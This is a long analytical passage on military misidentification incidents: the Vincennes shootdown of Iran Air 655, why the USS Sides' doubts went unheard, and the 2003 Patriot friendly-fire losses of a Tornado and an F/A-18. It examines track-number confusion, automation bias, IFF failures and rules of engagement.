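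The reviewers also disagreed about whether the reported descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the decision, and he said much the same about the F-14 label. Without that label, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it in the same way. If Crowe is right, much of the danger to the aircraft came from the standing order and existed before anyone misread anything. Yet Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information in his computer system, which suggests that the false reports did matter.

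### Track numbers 4474 and 4131

The Vincennes first reported the airliner over Link 11 as track 4474. About a minute later the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Vincennes's computer correctly merged the two tracks, kept 4131 and sent a message dropping 4474. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles from the Vincennes.

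An operator who still used 4474 for the airliner would then have read the other aircraft's altitude and speed. Fogarty's timeline gives one reading for that aircraft, between 11,000 and 12,000 feet at 448 knots, from 06:52, when an operator on the Vincennes selected it for five seconds. The timeline does not record that the aircraft was descending, although later retellings often add this detail, which would explain the crew's reports.

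*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compares the tape data with the crew's recollections using graphs, correlation and regression. Dotterway concludes that the analysis supports Rogers's own account, in which there was a track-number problem and a second aircraft, and that stress mattered less than the Navy had thought. In her view, the main failure was that the crew confused two aircraft and nothing in the system prompted them to correct the mistake.

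Her evidence is limited to the unclassified Fogarty report, Senate testimony and interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer. Regression can show that the recollections form a pattern unlike the airliner's flight, but that pattern could also come from crew members influencing each other or from memories of the aircraft falling after the hit.

The timing also counts against the theory. Track 4474 disappeared from the cruiser's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so it was gone by about 06:53:45 at the latest. By Fogarty's account, the altitude reports to Rogers first went wrong at roughly that time. The coordinator also called out ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, which were the airliner's. To get a false altitude from 4474, he would have had to combine one aircraft's range with another's altitude.

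Some details do fit a mix-up. Two operators remembered the aircraft starting to descend at around 20 miles, while 4474 was still in the system. The identification supervisor remembered a speed of 445 knots, which is close to the other aircraft's 448, and the airliner never flew much faster than 385. This may be coincidence.

Fogarty ruled out a "crossover" on the link because two aircraft never held the same track number at the same time. His finding applies to the network, but a person could still have used the old number after the computer correctly changed it. The number change is well documented, but it has not been proven that anyone misread the data as a result.

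### What the data link carried

The Vincennes transmitted the correct altitude over Link 11 throughout: 8,500 feet at 06:51, 10,500 at 06:53, 12,500 at 06:54 and 13,500 as the missile hit. The ship's computer was sending every other station on the link data that showed the aircraft climbing while people inside the ship were telling each other it was descending.

The "F-14" label spread by voice, from one operator to the rest of the combat information center and then over radio circuits to the task force commander, the Forrestal and the Sides. Fogarty's timeline records no Link 11 message that called the airliner an F-14. The Vincennes is therefore a much better example of people inside one station mistaking repetition for confirmation, and of a commander who lacked the network data that would have contradicted what he was told, than of a wrong label spreading through a data network.

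The network did contribute to the danger in a smaller way, by changing the aircraft's track number and allowing another ship to reuse the old one. The computers correctly matched two reports of one aircraft, but the renumbering created a risk that operators in a gunfight would use a track number that had come to refer to something else within three minutes.

### Stress, displays and the captain

The Navy's main explanation was stress combined with expectation. Because the crew's memories did not match the tapes, Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously changes new information to fit it. The coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 would descend, so he perceived a descent. *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears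 Captain, Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Crowe also publicly gave severe stress as the explanation.

This account fits the fact that the errors all pointed toward an attack, as random misreadings would not have. But the specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and nobody had measured the crew's stress or tested whether the same men read altitudes correctly in calmer conditions. Fogarty wrote only that stress "may have played a major role". The account is also hard to refute because it can explain almost any mismatch between what a screen showed and what someone remembered seeing.

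A second explanation is the design of the equipment. The large screens in front of Rogers could show a track's position, course, speed and label, but not altitude as it changed. Someone had to read the altitude as a number from a small text display on a console. Rogers usually left this to operators he considered better trained at it, and his own screen showed the gunfight. The IFF readout could also mislead, because it stayed pointed at the airfield after the aircraft had left. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", which is compatible with this criticism, because the design made the aircraft's change in altitude, the most useful fact about it, easy to miss.

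The way Rogers had organized his team made it worse. He had moved his best air defense officer into the adviser's seat beside him and given that officer the radio link to the task force commander. This left the ship's regular air defense post to an officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training and who repeatedly pressed the wrong button in response to the computer's prompts during the engagement. Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator took the lead because he saw weakness in the air defense post, and that everyone then accepted what he said. Crist concluded that the arrangement had removed a double check on information from the air defense consoles.

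Critics put more weight on Rogers himself, and the online encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655* notes that some analysts blamed an overly aggressive attitude. The investigation contains facts on both sides. The Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters while fighting the boats, which the rules allowed only in pursuit of an attacker who was still an imminent threat. Iran stressed in its case at the International Court of Justice that the airliner was in Iranian airspace when the missiles destroyed it. Rogers told investigators that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned toward him. He also held fire until the aircraft was well inside the 20 miles at which he had permission to shoot, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.

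Aggressiveness could explain why the cruiser was in a gunfight under a civil air route and why its captain had less than four minutes to think about an approaching aircraft, but not why his crew reported a descent that never happened. The explanations mostly account for different parts of the event. Stress and poor displays probably reinforced each other, since a tired or frightened operator is more likely to misread a number that is already hard to find.

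The Pentagon found no one culpable. Crist had censured one officer, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci ordered the censure withdrawn, as a second release of the US Department of Defense report shows.

### The Navy's response and TADMUS

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF readout follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and he wanted more work on separating crucial information from the rest. For training, Fogarty proposed that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civil transponder codes, close to simulated enemies. On its way to the Gulf in May 1988, the Vincennes had practiced picking out attacking aircraft among other traffic near an air base in the Philippines, but it had relied mainly on Mode 4, which airliners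 do not answer.

He also asked for research into stress on crews in highly automated warships. Crist further suggested adding measures of human performance to battle simulations, so that the Navy could see how overload affected the people at the consoles.

The Navy studied the subject in a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers put combat information center teams through simulated air defense problems and developed team training and experimental displays for them. Simulation gives researchers an advantage over Fogarty's team because they know what the simulated aircraft is doing, can record what each operator says about it, and can rerun the same problem with a different display or a differently trained crew. They can check whether a change helps people notice that an aircraft is climbing, although no simulation fully reproduces the fear of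 being attacked.

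## What USS Sides concluded and why it was not heard

On the morning of July 3, the frigate USS Sides was about 18 nautical miles northeast of the Vincennes, heading west through the Strait of Hormuz to meet and escort a merchant ship. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had joined the ship five weeks earlier. He followed the airliner on his own equipment and decided that it was not a threat. He then heard Captain Rogers announce by radio that he would shoot it down, but did not object.

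### What the frigate's crew could see

The Sides detected the airliner at 06:48, about a minute after takeoff, at 1,500 feet and a range of 32 miles. The crew had an air search radar, a missile guidance radar, an IFF set, a receiver that picks up aircraft radar signals, and the Link 11 data link. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, which draws on interviews with both captains, says Carlson saw virtually the same picture over the link as Rogers had on his large screens.

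The U.S. Department of Defense investigation records four reasons Carlson gave for his judgment: the aircraft would not come close to the Sides, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, his crew detected no radar signals from the aircraft, and there was no precedent for such an attack. In September 1989 he published an article in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. Stars and Stripes' *Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends* (1989) summarized his account: his radar had shown the aircraft climbing in a non-threatening way inside the commercial airway. He later told the U.S. Naval Institute that the aircraft was also slow and well within range of his missiles.

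Some of these reasons applied less well to the Vincennes. The aircraft's bearing and range at first detection indicated that it would have passed roughly 15 miles from the Sides, but it was flying almost straight at the cruiser. The lack of radar signals did not rule out an attack either, because Iran had more than 1,000 television-guided Maverick missiles, which a pilot could launch from up to 13 miles away without using radar against the target. The lack of signals was also consistent with an airliner, since none of the three American ships detected the Airbus's weather radar.

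The argument from precedent was stronger. According to the investigation, F-14s had flown patrols from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, and there was no record of F-14s being used to bomb ships. But Iranian F-4s had hit a tanker with Maverick missiles in February, and American intelligence had warned that Iran was adapting its aircraft for such attacks.

Carlson also had a clue that the aircraft might be an airliner, which he apparently did not use. He ordered his crew to point the missile guidance radar at it, because Iranian military pilots usually turned for home when they detected that radar. The aircraft kept coming. A determined attacker could have done the same, but airliners normally have no equipment to detect such a radar, and according to the investigation, Navy crews expected no reaction from them.

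### How independent the judgment was

The frigate had its own sensors, but Carlson's assumption that the contact was an F-14 came from the cruiser. In his account, his tactical action officer, who directed the ship's weapons, told him that the Vincennes had designated the contact as an F-14. Carlson accepted this and asked whether the F-14 was attacking. When he reviewed the evidence again after hearing Rogers's announcement, he still assumed the aircraft was an F-14 and disagreed with the Vincennes only about whether it was dangerous.

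Some of his crew identified the aircraft themselves. One operator challenged it, read a civil IFF code of 6707 and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and decided it was an Iranian "haj flight", the crews' nickname for the regular Flight 655 service. A second operator remembered the same conclusion. Others on the ship recalled the code as 6710 or just "6700 block". The real code was 6760, so their readings or memories were imprecise, but they all pointed to a civil flight. The code wasn't proof, since Iranian military aircraft also used civil codes at times and sometimes flew along the airways. Still, the identification was correct and did not start from the cruiser's label.

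It is harder to tell whether the Sides observed the climb independently. The Vincennes was sending the correct altitude over Link 11, so an altitude displayed aboard the Sides could have come from either ship. But the operator's reading of 7,000 feet came from the aircraft's own IFF reply, and several others on the frigate remembered the aircraft climbing. The investigators had no data tapes from the Sides to check any of this against. Its crew also made mistakes. The tactical action officer remembered the aircraft at about 10,000 feet as it left Bandar Abbas, but the Vincennes's tapes show it at 2,500 feet one minute after takeoff.

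The crew of the other American warship nearby, the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, could not settle whether the aircraft was an F-14. The ship was only about 5 miles from the Vincennes, but it had no Link 11, and its crew never had the airliner on radar. Like the other two crews, they detected no radar signals suggesting an F-14, but an F-14 with its radar off would have given the same result.

### Why the warning never reached Rogers

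The identification seems never to have left the Sides. The second operator said he and his colleague had reported the "haj flight" to the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson said he learned of it only after the missiles had hit. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the identification at almost the same moment as the launch, but the altitude the operator remembered suggests it came earlier. The tapes show the airliner passing 7,000 feet at 06:51. If he remembered correctly, men in the frigate's combat information center had identified the airliner two to three minutes before Rogers turned the firing key. Another man there recalled yelling about a commercial aircraft as the launch approached.

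Carlson had his own reason to object even without the identification. But when he heard Rogers's announcement, he began to doubt himself. Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, and Carlson remembered thinking, "He must know something I don't know," but the cruiser's crew did not have the evidence he assumed they had.

The chain of command also made it harder for Carlson to object. The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had made Rogers the anti-air warfare commander for the whole force. At about 06:50 or 06:51, the surface warfare commander in Bahrain also put the Sides under Rogers's tactical control. Carlson would have had to contradict a more senior officer who had just become his tactical commander and who was responsible for the force's air defense. The frigate normally reported its air picture to Less through Rogers's air defense adviser, who had already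 told Less that the aircraft was an F-14.

Still, Carlson could have spoken directly to Less. The Sides was monitoring the task force's execution circuit, the secure satellite voice link on which Rogers announced his intention to fire. One of Carlson's crew remembered the tactical action officer using it to report "birds affirm", meaning the ship was ready to engage with missiles. There was also a precedent for objecting to Rogers by radio. On June 2 Carlson's predecessor, Captain Robert Hattan, had protested when Rogers ordered the Sides to fall in behind an Iranian frigate. Headquarters in Bahrain took the Sides out of Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to back off. In his book, Rogers says he was the cautious one, though he later conceded that he had the date wrong. Unlike Carlson, Hattan was objecting to an order given to his own ship, and he had more than a few minutes to do it.

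Nobody seems to have asked the frigate Sides for its assessment. The investigation's timeline lists no such request from the Vincennes or from Less, who had no way to check the track himself.

The Sides broadcast the aircraft's civil code before the launch, but in a form that did not help. At 06:53 it warned the aircraft on the civil distress frequency, describing it by its position relative to the Vincennes and its 6700 code. The Vincennes's operator on that frequency remembered preparing to send a final warning when another ship sent one first. By the U.S. Naval Institute's timing, the Sides transmitted 40 seconds before the missiles left, or a little over 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key. But the warning was addressed to the pilot, and the timeline does not include anyone on the cruiser telling Rogers about the code.

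### An account given afterward

Carlson took some of the blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes his 1989 article: "I did not do the one thing that might have helped." He meant pressing for another look at the IFF evidence. He later said he might have gone back to Rogers if his operators had come forward with the identification.

This account is open to an obvious criticism, because Carlson gave all of it after learning that the aircraft was an airliner. He also disapproved of the Vincennes. In his article, he called the ship consistently aggressive, reported its nickname, "Robo Cruiser", and guessed that the crew wanted to show what Aegis could do. He may therefore have remembered his own doubts as stronger and earlier than they were.

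His accounts differ on timing. According to the investigation, he made his assessment at about 06:53, when he noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian P-3 patrol plane in the west. In the later interview, he said he had already judged the airliner harmless and was looking at the P-3 when he heard Rogers's announcement. He then checked the airliner again and saw it at about 7,000 feet, which fits 06:51. Fogarty's team had to estimate some times, but that doesn't explain why the altitude he remembered changed. He reached his judgment with about a minute left if the first version is right, or two to three minutes if the second is.

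The evidence that Carlson judged the aircraft not to be a threat is stronger than the evidence of when he did so. He told investigators about this judgment in July 1988, more than a year before the article. His admission that he kept quiet reflects badly on him, but it also lets him present himself as the captain who was right. No record from the time shows his doubt. At 06:48 his ship reported over Link 11 only that it had its weapons on the target. The warning with the civil code is better evidence, because it shows that somebody on the Sides had read the code before the launch.

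### Could a message have stopped the launch?

A message from Sides would have had to reach Rogers before he turned the firing key at 06:54:05, between two and three minutes after his announcement at 06:51. It would also have had to contain something new to him, because an officer in his combat information center had already suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers had not changed his mind.

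A useful message would have given the aircraft's bearing and range from the Vincennes, so that nobody could confuse it with another track. It would have reported that the Sides had the aircraft on its own radar, and that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting the civil code of a known airline service. Then it would have asked Rogers to hold fire and have someone read the altitude again. An officer could say all this in about 20 seconds. The best channel was the execution circuit, with the message addressed to both Rogers and Less by call sign because Rogers's adviser handled that circuit for him and was already convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

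Less might then have withdrawn his agreement, which rested partly on the F-14 identification. That alone would not have bound Rogers, because the rules gave every captain the duty to defend his ship and let him act without higher approval when there was no time to ask. Rogers himself would have had to be willing to let the aircraft come closer than about 10 miles. At that distance he would have had less chance of a second shot if the first missed, and his ship would have been within range of a Maverick, so his crew would have been in danger if the Sides was wrong.

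In his review of the investigation, Admiral Crowe argued that no captain could have weighed such a message. He wrote that commanders in combat "do not have the luxury" of resolving every conflict in their information. General Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was also fighting small boats, and a frigate's voice report contradicting his own Aegis crew might have seemed like one more confused message. He could have reasoned, as Carlson did, that the other ship must be missing something.

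The argument that there was too little time is strong for the last half minute. The investigation concluded that only about 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first false report of a descent and the decision to fire. A second ship's report that the aircraft was climbing would have been most useful then, because it would have directly contradicted the false report, but there was almost no time to act on it. The argument is less convincing for 06:51 and 06:52, when the Vincennes had time to ask for permission to fire and Less had time to answer. A dissent on the same circuit would have taken about as long. Rogers was also still willing to wait for evidence, since he held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles.

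Crowe's published review mentions the Sides only as a ship under Rogers's command and does not discuss Carlson's assessment. Carlson told the investigators that there had been enough information to prevent the shootdown if people had processed it properly. He was probably right about the information. A specific message by 06:52 had a reasonable chance of making someone on the Vincennes check the altitude on the console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. It is much less certain that this would have stopped Rogers from firing, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been coming toward him and he had a standing order to assume it was an enemy.

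## The Patriot incidents of March 2003: a Tornado and an F-16

In the first days of the 2003 Iraq war, a U.S. Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from a raid on Baghdad. The missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams. The battery's own computer had given the crew the wrong label for the aircraft, whereas on the Vincennes the wrong label had come from the crew and spread by voice. The Patriot crew had no data link through which another unit could have contradicted the computer.

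The main public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The Board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and shared information with a parallel U.S. Army investigation.

### The return to Ali Al Salem

The Tornado was the second of a pair, flying with a larger group of coalition aircraft. Before engine start, the ground crew tested its IFF in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, and found it working. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, the aircrew noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. The missile hit at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, when the aircraft was at 17,938 feet and the pilot had just begun his descent toward Ali Al Salem Air Base. The aircraft was 16 miles from the base, according to BBC News'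 *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006).

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals, and the display showed it heading directly at the battery. The battery queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. If the classification was correct and they waited, the missile could destroy the radar and perhaps kill them. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defense, and they did.

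The computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending toward its base without replying to IFF met them. The computer's classification already depended partly on the missing reply, so the crew's unanswered IFF query added little support for it. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

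The Army had some warning that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The defense analyst Paul Scharre found that operational testing had revealed the fault, but nobody had corrected it or included it in operator training. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on software and military accidents, cites his finding and blames a development process in which soldiers try the software only when it is too late to redesign it.

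That may explain how the fault survived, but the battery might not have needed new software to avoid it. McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), says the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand if the battalion had told them to.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, doubted the official account. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, he argues that the only anti-radiation missile in the area was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado can't have been going much faster than 0.8 times the speed of sound. He wanted the Army to explain how its software had confused the two. One possible explanation is that the criteria were written to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world, and so may have included slow ones. Outsiders cannot check this because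 the Ministry of Defence did not publish the criteria.

Postol also inferred that the battery's data recorder had been off, in which case nobody could be sure the battery had queried the Tornado properly. McCarthy writes that the battery had a recorder and received no replies, but this does not establish whether the recorder was running. The better evidence for a fault in the Tornado is that the Board found no firm sign that its transponder replied to any query during the mission. The Board also found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout the engagement.

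### Eight contributory factors

The Board listed eight contributory factors. The first three concerned how Patriot crews decided to fire: the missile classification criteria, the rules of engagement, and the crew's firing doctrine and training. The Board judged that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The training also covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not focus on recognizing false alarms. The Board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

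Two more factors were the battery's limited communications and its lack of codes for Mode 1, a simple unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had voice and data links to the headquarters. The Board thought the limited communications might have made the codes harder to obtain.

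The last three factors were on the British side or in the planning of the airspace. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew the IFF had failed, and the Board found the instructions for flying without it misleading. A British Rapier missile unit regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, but it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. Finally, the planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were. The pilot followed the published speeds and heights, and the computer classified the resulting descent as an attack.

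The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff and that the cockpit warning work for every kind of failure. With either measure, Main and Williams could have learned that their transponder was not responding.

### "Perceived self-defense"

U.S. Central Command reached a narrower conclusion, attributing the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the command's finding that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules. The command found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

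The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it treated the transponder failure as one cause among several. Caplin (2004), the defense minister who presented the findings to Parliament, also listed the broad criteria for identifying missiles and the weak rules of engagement. This explanation is the better one because some transponders will always fail in a large air campaign, and commanders can plan for that. On this night, a single failure that the pilot could not see was enough to make the aircraft a target during a normal landing approach.

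Hawley likewise calls the shot a permissible self-defense engagement and says the crew did what the Army had trained it to do. This is a fair defense of the soldiers, but it strengthens the case against the rules and the training, because a crew that followed both still killed two allies.

Andrew Walker, the coroner at the 2006 inquest in Oxford, was harsher. He called the deaths "entirely avoidable", criticized the decision to put the battery so close to a busy flight path, and said its crew was inadequately trained. The Ministry of Defence had described the same crew as "fully trained". Both descriptions could be true if the soldiers had completed a course that didn't teach what they needed that night. Hawley's account suggests this, since the Army's postwar inquiry criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over critical thinking.

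The benefit of better training is less clear. According to *Machine Failing*, even experienced operators probably could not have greatly reduced the risk, because they had so little time and information to overrule the computer. The Board's point about delay suggests that a more skeptical crew might have avoided the shot by waiting. But the soldiers believed a missile was coming at them, and nothing on their screens gave them reason to doubt it.

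### What a wider picture would have shown

The Tornado shootdown was an error made in isolation. The battery's own computer mislabeled the aircraft, and the public record shows no other station that supplied or confirmed the label. McCarthy points out that the crew's only means of telling whose aircraft it was, a Mode 4 reply, failed.

The Board thought a better view of the wider situation would probably have led the crew to identify the Tornado as friendly even without a working IFF. The Tornado was one of a pair in a group of coalition aircraft returning from Iraq, and it was following the published speeds and heights toward a coalition base. If a radar aircraft or a control center had tracked it out of Iraq, its track would have been many minutes old. A fast anti-radiation missile flies for only a few minutes, so the track's age alone would have been a reason to doubt the symbol.

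The Ministry of Defence's summary does not record which stations were tracking the Tornado or how they had labeled it. McCarthy found no mention in the official reports of an air traffic control system, such as an AWACS, querying it. Other stations may have labeled it "unknown" because its IFF was silent, but even an unknown aircraft label would have contradicted the battery's classification of it as a missile.

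McCarthy argues that the voice relay was too slow for the crew to ask battalion headquarters about the track within a minute. A data link could have put another unit's identification on their screen before they had to decide. The relay would have been more useful earlier in the day, when there was time to pass along narrower missile criteria, the Mode 1 codes, or a warning that friendly aircraft would be descending nearby. McCarthy says the battalion headquarters was near the battery, at Camp Doha in Kuwait, which the Ministry of Defence's summary doesn't mention.

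The Mode 1 codes alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. If its transponder had lost power, it would not have replied in either Mode 1 or Mode 4. A link to only the neighboring battery might not have helped either, because another Patriot computer using the same broad criteria could also have classified the descending aircraft as a missile. The Patriot crew needed a source of information that did not depend on the transponder or on Patriot's missile criteria.

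Postol asked why the Army let a battery fire when it couldn't speak directly to its headquarters. The battery's main job was to protect troops from missiles, and taking it out of action until its equipment arrived would have left a gap. The Army could perhaps have let it engage ballistic missiles but required permission to fire at anything else, though this would have risked losing the radar to a real anti-radiation missile. McCarthy recommends that the Army reconsider whether batteries should operate alone where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. After the shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which gave people more time to think but gave an isolated crew no new information.

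### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On March 24, the day after the shootdown, an American F-16 hit a Patriot radar with a real anti-radiation missile. *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident* (Dewitte, 2003) reports that the aircraft was on its way to a mission near Baghdad. Central Command said that the battery, about 30 miles south of Najaf, had locked its radar on the jet, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

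A fighter's warning receiver alerts the pilot when a radar is tracking the aircraft closely, as a missile battery would before firing. The alert does not show that the battery has labeled the aircraft hostile. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery locked on and "prepared to fire", while Central Command's statement mentioned only the lock. The battery may have misidentified the F-16, but only the pilot's mistake is established. The Air Force maintained that he did not know the radar was an American Patriot, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

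Accounts differ on how the soldiers escaped injury. An American official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said the radar stood some distance from the main battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, an unattended battery had been tracking a friendly jet. But StrategyPage gives no source and may have garbled what happened. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was there, told CBS that when the HARM hit, "We all thought we were under Iraqi mortar attack."

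The military historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art, wrote that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some released chaff (metal strips that confuse radar), maneuvered hard and called an AWACS aircraft to get the battery to break the lock. Another F-16 pilot said of the damaged battery, "that's one radar they can't target us with any more". His remark shows how badly pilots' trust in Patriot had broken down, but it isn't evidence that the pilot who fired knew whose radar it was.

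The F-16 pilot's mistake also supports the case for better connection. Iraq had no Patriots, so he would have known the battery was friendly from either its position on his display or a correct reading of its radar type. He might also have learned this by calling an AWACS, if its controllers knew where the battery was and could answer before he fired.

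## The F/A-18 shot down in April 2003 after three stations agreed

Soon after midnight on April 2, 2003, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot battery near Karbala in central Iraq shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot crew thought an Iraqi ballistic missile was coming at them. They had more reason for their mistake than the crew that shot down the Tornado, because another battery and the battalion's command post had reported the same missile. This is the clearest known case of several air defense stations making the same mistake together.

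U.S. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings and published only a summary. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the main points. Hawley, the Army psychologist, later described the launch, drawing on documents his team had read from the Army's inquiries. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) reported what he had seen as a television journalist living with the battalion before and during the invasion, but he had left by April 2 and relied on unnamed sources for that night. These accounts agree on the outline, but not on what the radars had detected or whether anyone meant to fire.

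### Three reports of one missile

White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. More than 1,000 aircraft were over Iraq every day, according to UPI (2003). Pilots followed "airborne highways" meant to keep them clear of each other and of Patriot batteries. In his last e-mail home, White named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns.

According to Central Command, the crew of one battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's Information and Coordination Central, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, the crew of another battery, closer to the front, also detected the jet and concluded that it was a missile heading for them and the troops they were defending. The operators at all three stations grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

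The three stations were probably all detecting the same object, but that was not evidence that it was a missile. The center worked from the batteries' radar data, so its agreement added no new observation. The second battery had its own radar, but it was the same kind and used the same kind of classification software.

It is less clear how the second battery got the label. Its crew may have relied on their own computer's classification, but the center had already designated a missile track by then, and Patriot units in a battalion share their tracks. Riggs's sources said the symbol on the second battery's screen indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile. The label may have spread through the network, or two similar systems may have separately made the same error for the same reason, which then looked like confirmation on the network. Both could have happened within those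 few seconds.

The screen also showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the second battery's own position. The impact point mattered because Patriot crews do not fire at every missile. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson who said crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. But the computer calculates the launch and impact points by extending a track backward and forward along a missile's path. Because both points were derived from the track and its label, they could not confirm that the track or the label was correct.

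A working transponder might not have saved White. According to press reports from May 2003 collected on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), the system is not designed to look for an IFF reply from anything it has identified as a missile, because missiles have no transponders. The battery that shot down the Tornado did query a track labeled as an anti-radiation missile, so this limit may have applied only to ballistic missiles. If it did apply on April 2, labeling White's F/A-18 as a missile prevented one of the quickest checks that could have exposed the error.

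### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the computer could prepare an engagement, and only the lack of a ready launcher kept it from firing. If the computer already had a missile track, making a launcher ready would fire it.

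The tactical director at the battalion center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launchers, because a battery's crew would still have had to approve the shot.

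Central Command's version sounds much more deliberate. In The Washington Post's paraphrase of the summary, the center "ordered that two missiles be launched". The paraphrase may account for the difference, or investigators may have described the order by its effect. Ten months earlier, Riggs had reported that an officer at the center told the battery to bring its launchers up to operate, which "cocked the gun" for an automated launch of two missiles. Two accounts therefore support Hawley on the form of the order, but only Hawley describes what the director meant.

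Some evidence supports his reading. He writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement, which is an odd charge if the board thought the director had wrongly ordered a launch. But Riggs's sources said another battery received "orders to launch" at the second F/A-18 that night, which suggests someone at the center did intend to fire. The sources may have been loosely describing the same kind of order to ready the launchers.

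Hawley's account of how the launch happened is more convincing, but it is less clear how much the misunderstanding changed the outcome. The director believed a missile was seconds from hitting his soldiers, and he might well have ordered a launch anyway. The unintended launch removed whatever time was left for someone to examine the track and change their mind.

Hawley thought the proposed reprimand was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The board believed there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. But Navy officials told White's father that White had radioed that he saw two missiles launch. They said the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds as he tried to evade them. If that is right, the director had less than 10 seconds to realize he had caused a launch, decide the track was wrong and have the missiles destroyed. Central Command's spokeswoman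 said in 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so commanders presumably did not follow the board's recommendation.

### A phantom missile or a misread jet

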